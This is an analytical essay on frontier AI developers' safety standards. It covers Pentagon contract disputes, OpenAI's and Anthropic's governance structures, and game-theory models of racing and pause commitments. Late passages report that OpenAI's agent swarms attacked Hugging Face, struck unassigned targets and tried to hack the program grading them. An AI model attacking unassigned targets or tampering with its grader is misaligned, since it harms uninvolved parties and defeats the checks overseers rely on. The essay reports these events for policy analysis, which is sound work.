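Amodei has described a disagreement about how to build the technology and whom to trust with it. In later interviews he said his group believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he hadn't left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because the company was selling its technology, and that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He cared about whether a company did these things cautiously and honestly. He had decided it was more productive to build his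 own company than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI's doesn't make clear why senior safety staff left with Amodei. Anthropic soon became a product company and a direct rival to OpenAI. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, also gains customers and recruits from its reputation for being more careful than OpenAI.

The split comes closer to an experiment than the other comparisons because the two groups had shared an employer, a country, a technology and a belief in scaling up AI models. More than five years later, their companies score 0.38 points apart, and only Google DeepMind comes near them. The founders' disagreement may explain the gap, which is widest in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. Both companies may rank so high because they grew out of a laboratory that employed safety researchers before it had many products to sell.

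Some of those researchers' successors have also left. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports that people responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Public resignations don't show that a company has the worst standards, because a company with no safety team has no safety staff to resign.

### How the bans on military work ended

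Staff had their clearest victory at Google. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter of protest and at least a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons. The Maven contract was worth less than $10 million, so giving it up was fairly cheap, though Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion cloud contract.

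That victory didn't last. In 2024 Google dismissed more than 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025 it removed the weapons promise from its principles, and Hassabis and a colleague cited a "complex geopolitical landscape". In April 2026 about 600 employees asked the company not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. Days later, reports confirmed that the Pentagon would use Gemini on classified networks. Staff pressure probably explains Google's strict rule in 2018, but by 2026 that pressure was too weak to bring one back.

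The other bans ended in similar ways. OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. Meta made an exception for American agencies, defence contractors and close allies in November 2024. Anthropic offered Claude to defence customers through the data company Palantir at about the same time. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

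Most of these companies gave much the same reason, that democracies need better AI than their authoritarian rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that Altman has made the same case for American AI generally. Because the companies share this argument, it can't explain why they answered the Pentagon so differently in 2026.

### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

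In January 2026, Claude reportedly appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the Future of Life Institute, this reportedly helped start a dispute over how the military could use the model. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use", which would have left Anthropic with no contractual right to object to anything the law permitted.

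Amodei refused on 26 February. He ruled out mass surveillance of people inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He said that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included either use. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He said that current models weren't reliable enough, so he might accept such weapons once models are. He also agreed that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions.

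The two sides disagreed about who should set limits where the law sets none. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had promised in January to use AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". One argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove it, unlike Amodei. But a supplier normally has the right to decline work, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

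Anthropic lost the contract because of its answer, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a "supply chain risk". Officials normally reserve that label for foreign entities and had never before applied it to an American company. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 10 March, alleging illegal retaliation for protected speech. The government was not entirely consistent, because in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

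OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal. Critics found loopholes that could allow mass surveillance, and OpenAI quickly amended the contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sources. The new wording came close to Anthropic's first limit, although the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute. For weapons, OpenAI relied on existing law, its safety systems, the contract's wording and a rule that its models would run only in the cloud. A cloud-only model is hard to build into a drone that must work without a connection, but it can still help someone choose a target. OpenAI kept the business but faced a public backlash.

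Google didn't publicly seek firm guarantees. It said that it remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This statement of principle leaves the Pentagon to judge what oversight is appropriate. The visible downside for Google was dissent among its staff.

xAI had little to negotiate because it had advertised what its models could do for soldiers and had said little about safeguards or limits. A December 2025 agreement had already opened Grok-based tools to about three million military and civilian personnel. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded details of Grok's access to classified networks, citing its antisemitic output and its advice on committing murder. The institute recorded no subsequent commercial penalty for xAI.

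Anthropic therefore sacrificed much more than the others for its limits. But the limits are narrow. They don't forbid the military from using Claude to find, rank or recommend targets, provided a person makes the final decision. On 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement, missiles hit the girls' school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 to 180. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude may have been involved through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Anthropic's partner Palantir supplies. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence.

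Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, told Krishan that Anthropic's limits cover types of use rather than outcomes, so a lethal mistake by Claude would not breach them. One reply is that a human decision-maker can catch errors and is rightly held responsible, but this depends on how the person decides. An officer who spends an hour checking a recommendation adds a real safeguard, while one who approves dozens in that hour probably adds very little, yet Anthropic's rule treats both alike.

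### Lower standards or different ethics

A company may score badly because it fails to do what it says is right, or because it has a different idea of what is right. The second explanation is more likely if the company states its view openly, defends it with reasons and keeps to it even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

Much of xAI's record simply reflects a lower standard. The company broke its promise to share test results, and no serious ethical position justifies what people could do with Grok. OpenAI also appears to have fallen short in its February 2026 deal for classified networks, since it changed the wording after critics objected.

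Mensch, by contrast, makes a serious argument that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" in military work, because a defence ministry has more legitimacy to make them than a technology supplier does. Someone who thinks that companies already have too much power could reasonably prefer this to Amodei's position. However, Mensch also accepts that Mistral must choose whom it works with, so the company still makes an ethical decision when it agrees to a sale. His view is also good for business, which makes it harder to tell how firmly he holds it. There is better evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because it gave up the Pentagon contract and, by its own account, several hundred million dollars in revenue from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

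Mistral makes a similar argument for open models, based on independence. A government or company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data abroad, and an American supplier can't cut it off. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it also presented openness as an alternative to control of AI by a few large companies, and as a way for outsiders to examine and improve the technology. A safety index based on the developer's own controls will tend to miss these benefits. But a criminal who downloads the model gains the same independence. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the model is, so the case for open release is much stronger for a small translation model than for one that can plan a cyberattack.

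Altman also defends wide access, and he is unusually direct about the harm he would accept in return. In October 2026 he told *Politico* that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI and for people "having the agency". He said he wouldn't give up those benefits to guarantee that there would be no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He excluded catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control. According to Sunil, Altman said in another interview that a 10% chance of AI killing people by the end of the decade would be unacceptable.

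Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, presented these remarks as pushback against Anthropic's call for slower development. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, points out that Altman had backed that call three weeks earlier. His disagreement with Amodei was about regulation and access. Altman said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, but called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.

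The general principle is hard to reject, because societies accept deaths on the road in return for the usefulness of cars, and a company that refused to release anything anyone could misuse would release nothing. But Altman's examples are mostly of people misusing AI, and some of the harm has come from OpenAI's own testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Nobody had asked Hugging Face to accept that risk, and it got no benefit in return.

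Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, made a related objection, rejecting the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should make this decision for everyone else. Someone could agree with how Altman weighs benefits and harms but still agree with DeSantis about who should decide. Altman had already addressed this question in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fortune (2025) reported. He said that OpenAI consults philosophers and ethicists about its Model Spec and that he aims for a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". He also said that he and the board make the final decisions, which means they determine how much weight each view gets at OpenAI.

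## Do boards, trusts and nonprofit owners hold companies to their standards?

OpenAI's board shares final decisions with Altman and can also dismiss him. Directors of any American company can dismiss its chief executive, and they normally need only a majority vote. Whether they would do so to defend an ethical standard depends a good deal on who chose them and who can remove them.

| Developer | Who can dismiss the person in charge | Who chooses those people |
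| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its board of seven | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and the founders' special share decides the other three |
| OpenAI | Its board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | The management of its owner, Alphabet | Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin elect with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Its board | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
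| xAI | The management of its owner, SpaceX | Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and has most of the votes |

At Meta and xAI, the person the board is supposed to supervise chooses its members. Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but his shares carry ten votes each. If the directors dismissed him, he could replace them with people who would reinstate him. Other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has voted them down. Musk has the same protection at SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026.

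At Google DeepMind, Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for several years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. So nobody at DeepMind could have legally blocked Google's decision to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons. Insiders also control some Chinese developers. A partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors, and the founder Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek.

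Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three for-profit companies that had ever given a separate body the job of putting a public mission above investors' wishes: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026) describes their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Companies must register their shares and describe how they are run before selling to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its chartered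 purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each of these. Suppose a company's managers want to release a model now and its safety staff ask for three more months of testing. Either choice would satisfy the law, provided the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and didn't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. The duty therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety but hardly ever requires them to do so.

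Few people can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. Delaware allows only shareholders to bring such a case, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by a model might sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to balance. Shareholders have little reason to sue to make their own company less profitable. A company can also give up the status, usually by a majority shareholder vote. xAI, which started in 2023 as a similar kind of company in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

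### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once had more freedom from investors than either company's directors have now. Until 2025, a nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

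By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

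The directors' legal power to dismiss the chief executive was never in doubt. They lost because almost everyone who could build OpenAI's models was ready to leave and build them elsewhere. The directors had barely explained their decision, although a board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs the staff to accept its reasons.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. Gioino writes that Altman's dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. But a law firm hired by OpenAI's next board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. It found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost before a federal jury in May 2026, some of the former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

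Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and several researchers who cared most about safety left. He and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever gave that company permanent rights a year later, and later spun off its ice cream business.

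Two failures are too few to prove that such bodies always fail, but in both cases the directors had a formal veto and depended on people who could bypass it.

### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have kept shares in the business but lost control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so they could go to court to stop a charity from giving away its assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, after the attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

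- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business, and within a year the Foundation needed a second director who was also only on its own board.
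- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The safety condition is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it excludes profit from the decision. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, and they are supposed to ignore profit when discussing a model's safety but consider it when discussing almost anything else.

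The Foundation filled the second seat on 9 September 2026 with Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. He joined Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation's other nine directors also sit on the board of the business. Christiano and Kolter can ask awkward questions and record their dissent, but they can't outvote the other nine.

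On the agreement's first anniversary, the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on its compliance. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent". They also criticised it for dissolving safety teams and dropping the word "safely" from its mission. They pointed to its $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes.

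The site is advocacy, and some of its complaints are weaker than others. The campaigners object that Christiano was appointed only six weeks before the deadline, but OpenAI still met it. Fried considers the missing word fairly unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. The complaint about the overlap is stronger, but the attorneys general knowingly accepted the overlap.

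When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argued that the nonprofit remained in control and would have far more money for its mission because it owned about a quarter of a very valuable company. The stake benefits the Foundation's charitable work, but it also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for stronger state safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

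Fried worries that the Foundation could harm investors, which is almost the reverse of the campaigners' concern. He told Gioino that its directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon, but that their successors could do as much damage as the board of 2023. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for easier terms if the structure puts off buyers when the company sells shares to the public.

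### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed its governance structure before the company had much to lose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Together they own a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees personally hold no equity in the company.

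Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with them. A waiting period before trustees could take jobs there would reduce this problem.

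Anthropic's trustees can't give orders about strategy or daily management, because the company's registration statement gives them no authority over either, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop Anthropic from releasing a model, they would have to persuade the managers, or persuade their chosen directors to vote against the managers. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. The trustees do get advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

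The Trust even lost its majority on the board for several months in 2026. A pseudonymous analyst, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the certificate of incorporation that applied before the company listed its shares. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the Trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the board had split along those lines over a release, he would have won. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

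For years outsiders also couldn't tell who could abolish the Trust. Lawyers who had helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that this would become harder over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never published the details, so nobody could check whether the Trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The details were still secret on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque. Four days later Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its registration statement, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's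 $42bn chip notes* (2026).

### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing gave the seven founders one jointly owned share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). While all seven remain, any four of them can therefore outvote all other investors combined on these matters. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

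This protects the company from investors who might want it to spend less on safety. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the Trust's share never expires.

But the listing also changes who can restrain the Trust. In June, Fried thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because a large majority of its investors could end the Trust, and he expected this threat to stop the trustees from going too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the managers the Trust is meant to check now have a large say in whether it can do so.

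The employees' role could be a safeguard, since many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's staff own shares that a long delay could make less valuable. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their special voting stock, so those who leave for a rival in protest lose their vote.

Listing makes the public benefit duty somewhat easier to enforce. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. At that price, 2% of the shares would cost about $35 billion, but shareholders in a listed company can sue if they hold just $2 million worth. Many pension funds and some rich individuals could now meet that threshold. They would still have to show that the directors had failed to balance the three interests at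 all, or had balanced them in bad faith or quite unreasonably.

Some people who care about AI safety expect the listing to make Anthropic less careful. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company still aims to show that careful development can succeed commercially. It is far too early to tell from the company's conduct who is right.

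### Does the structure predict what a company does?

The public record shows very few decisions that any of these bodies has stopped. OpenAI's old board removed the company's chief executive, who returned five days later. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for releases to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed one. In June 2026, Fried described Anthropic's Trust as untested. These bodies may have won arguments in private, and a chief executive may drop a plan because he expects the board to refuse it. Outsiders can't give them credit for that, because they can't distinguish a body that quietly prevents bad decisions from one that does nothing.

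Anthropic has made expensive choices for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei, the chief executive, lists several, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Because he supported all of these himself, they are good evidence about him but weak evidence about the Trust, which is meant for cases where the chief executive wants something else. The Trust also didn't prevent the company from giving up its promise to stop development unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable.

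The two companies with a mission body have the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, but this is limited evidence that the structure raises standards. The comparison is partly circular, because companies get credit for legal structure in the index's governance grade. Without that grade, OpenAI's five other letter grades average 2.12, close to the 2.00 for Google DeepMind, which has no mission body. Meta and xAI are each controlled by one man, yet Meta scores twice as high. Founders who already care about safety are also more likely to set up a trust, so the trust may be a result of their standards rather than a cause.

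Military work also shows that a company's governance structure predicts its everyday conduct poorly. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses while a nonprofit board had full control, and Google, with an ordinary corporate board, dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. Structure probably matters more when someone wants to change who owns or controls the company. OpenAI's nonprofit very likely kept control in 2025 only because it was a charity that the attorneys general could act to protect.

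Those two officials are also the only people discussed here whom voters elect. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, the Foundation's directors fill their own vacancies, and shareholders vote according to how much they own. None of them has to explain decisions to the public, and the public can't remove them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does end with a commentary from the Trust, and Daniela Amodei writes in its foreword that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work", but the public has no vote on who writes that account.

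## Why do standards weaken under competition?

A trust or safety committee can restrain only its own company. If it delays a model for three months, a rival can win customers in that time, so even directors who put safety first have to guess what other companies will do.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are developing similar models. Each can pace itself, which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up, or it can race. What a company gets depends on both choices:

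| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

The numbers cover everything the company cares about, including profit and the risk of a disaster. A company that races alone wins the market but runs more risk than if both had paced, so it gets 3 instead of 4. A company that paces alone loses its customers and gets nothing.

If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so the rival must be at least two-thirds likely to pace. A company that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down.

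In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that the AI race is what game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Landemore and Tang think AI companies need assurance that their competitors are also limiting their pace, but don't need to be forced to do so.

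The game changes if the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the company expects that a short lead would let it dominate the market for decades. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Each company races even if it is certain the other will pace, so both get 2 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance can't solve it. It needs enforcement, such as a fine. A fine of more than 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine of 1.5 would turn the game back into a stag hunt, in which pacing is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to pace. So even fairly weak enforcement can help if companies can also check on each other.

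Promises alone give little assurance in either game. A company that plans to race gets more if its rival paces (3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt), so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

Adding companies also makes the stag hunt harder. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races, each rival must be about 90% likely to slow down for there to be a roughly two-thirds chance that all four do (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

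People disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between AI companies. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the usual argument for racing treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects this argument, claiming that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is. This can happen because, if a rival will release a dangerous AI system anyway, a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had held back, so the size of the disaster gives the company no reason to wait. That reasoning fails if holding back makes the rival slower or more careful, so the two papers differ partly over how much one competitor's restraint influences another's.

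### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the danger changes with the number of competitors and with what they know about each other. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

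A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own project more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless the figure was above 1 to begin with.

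With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the danger in every row of the table, and in this example more knowledge of capabilities never lowers it. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts its precautions until the second team would gain nothing by cutting further. At maximum enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

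As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

The percentages depend on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins everything. Real companies share a market, so they lose less by being slightly behind and have less reason to take risks over a small gap. But frontier developers know a lot about each other's capabilities, because outsiders test and rank new models soon after release.

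The result about information is consistent with the case for assurance, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing how it behaves. A developer has a reason to hurry if a leaderboard shows a competitor a week behind, but it has a reason to wait if an inspector reports that the same competitor is completing its safety tests.

### What happened to the pause commitments

The leading companies' safety frameworks have changed in the direction these models predict. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to pause training if its AI systems' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3, in 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, which could mean freedom to correct a badly drawn rule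 or to keep up with competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

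Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its May 2024 framework provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding further precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Under Meta's first framework, published in February 2025 and since replaced, the company would stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's product already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model might not have met that condition.

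The argument for these clauses is sensible. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a company protects almost nobody by withholding an equally capable one. OpenAI's conditions also prevent the simplest downward spiral, because two companies that each promised to stay more protective than the other could never undercut each other. However, one developer without such a promise could lower the standard for everyone else, and the companies themselves decide whether its safeguards are comparable.

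Competition probably isn't the only cause. The early thresholds were vague and the companies had little experience with them, so some revision was likely anyway. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind included their rivals' conduct in the conditions, which is hard to explain without competition.

### The call to pace the frontier

People inside the companies asked for much of 2026 for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

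On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) describes.

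In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

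He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
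- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

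According to Landemore and Tang, Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same pledge on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". People who want to slow down would reply this way, but so would people who want their rivals to slow down. Altman's pledge is the better evidence because outsiders can check whether he keeps it. Landemore and Tang doubt that it goes far enough, since evaluators whom a company engages, using risk thresholds the company chose, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly to act as a witness whom all sides can believe.

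Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. The leading company has more to gain than the others from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

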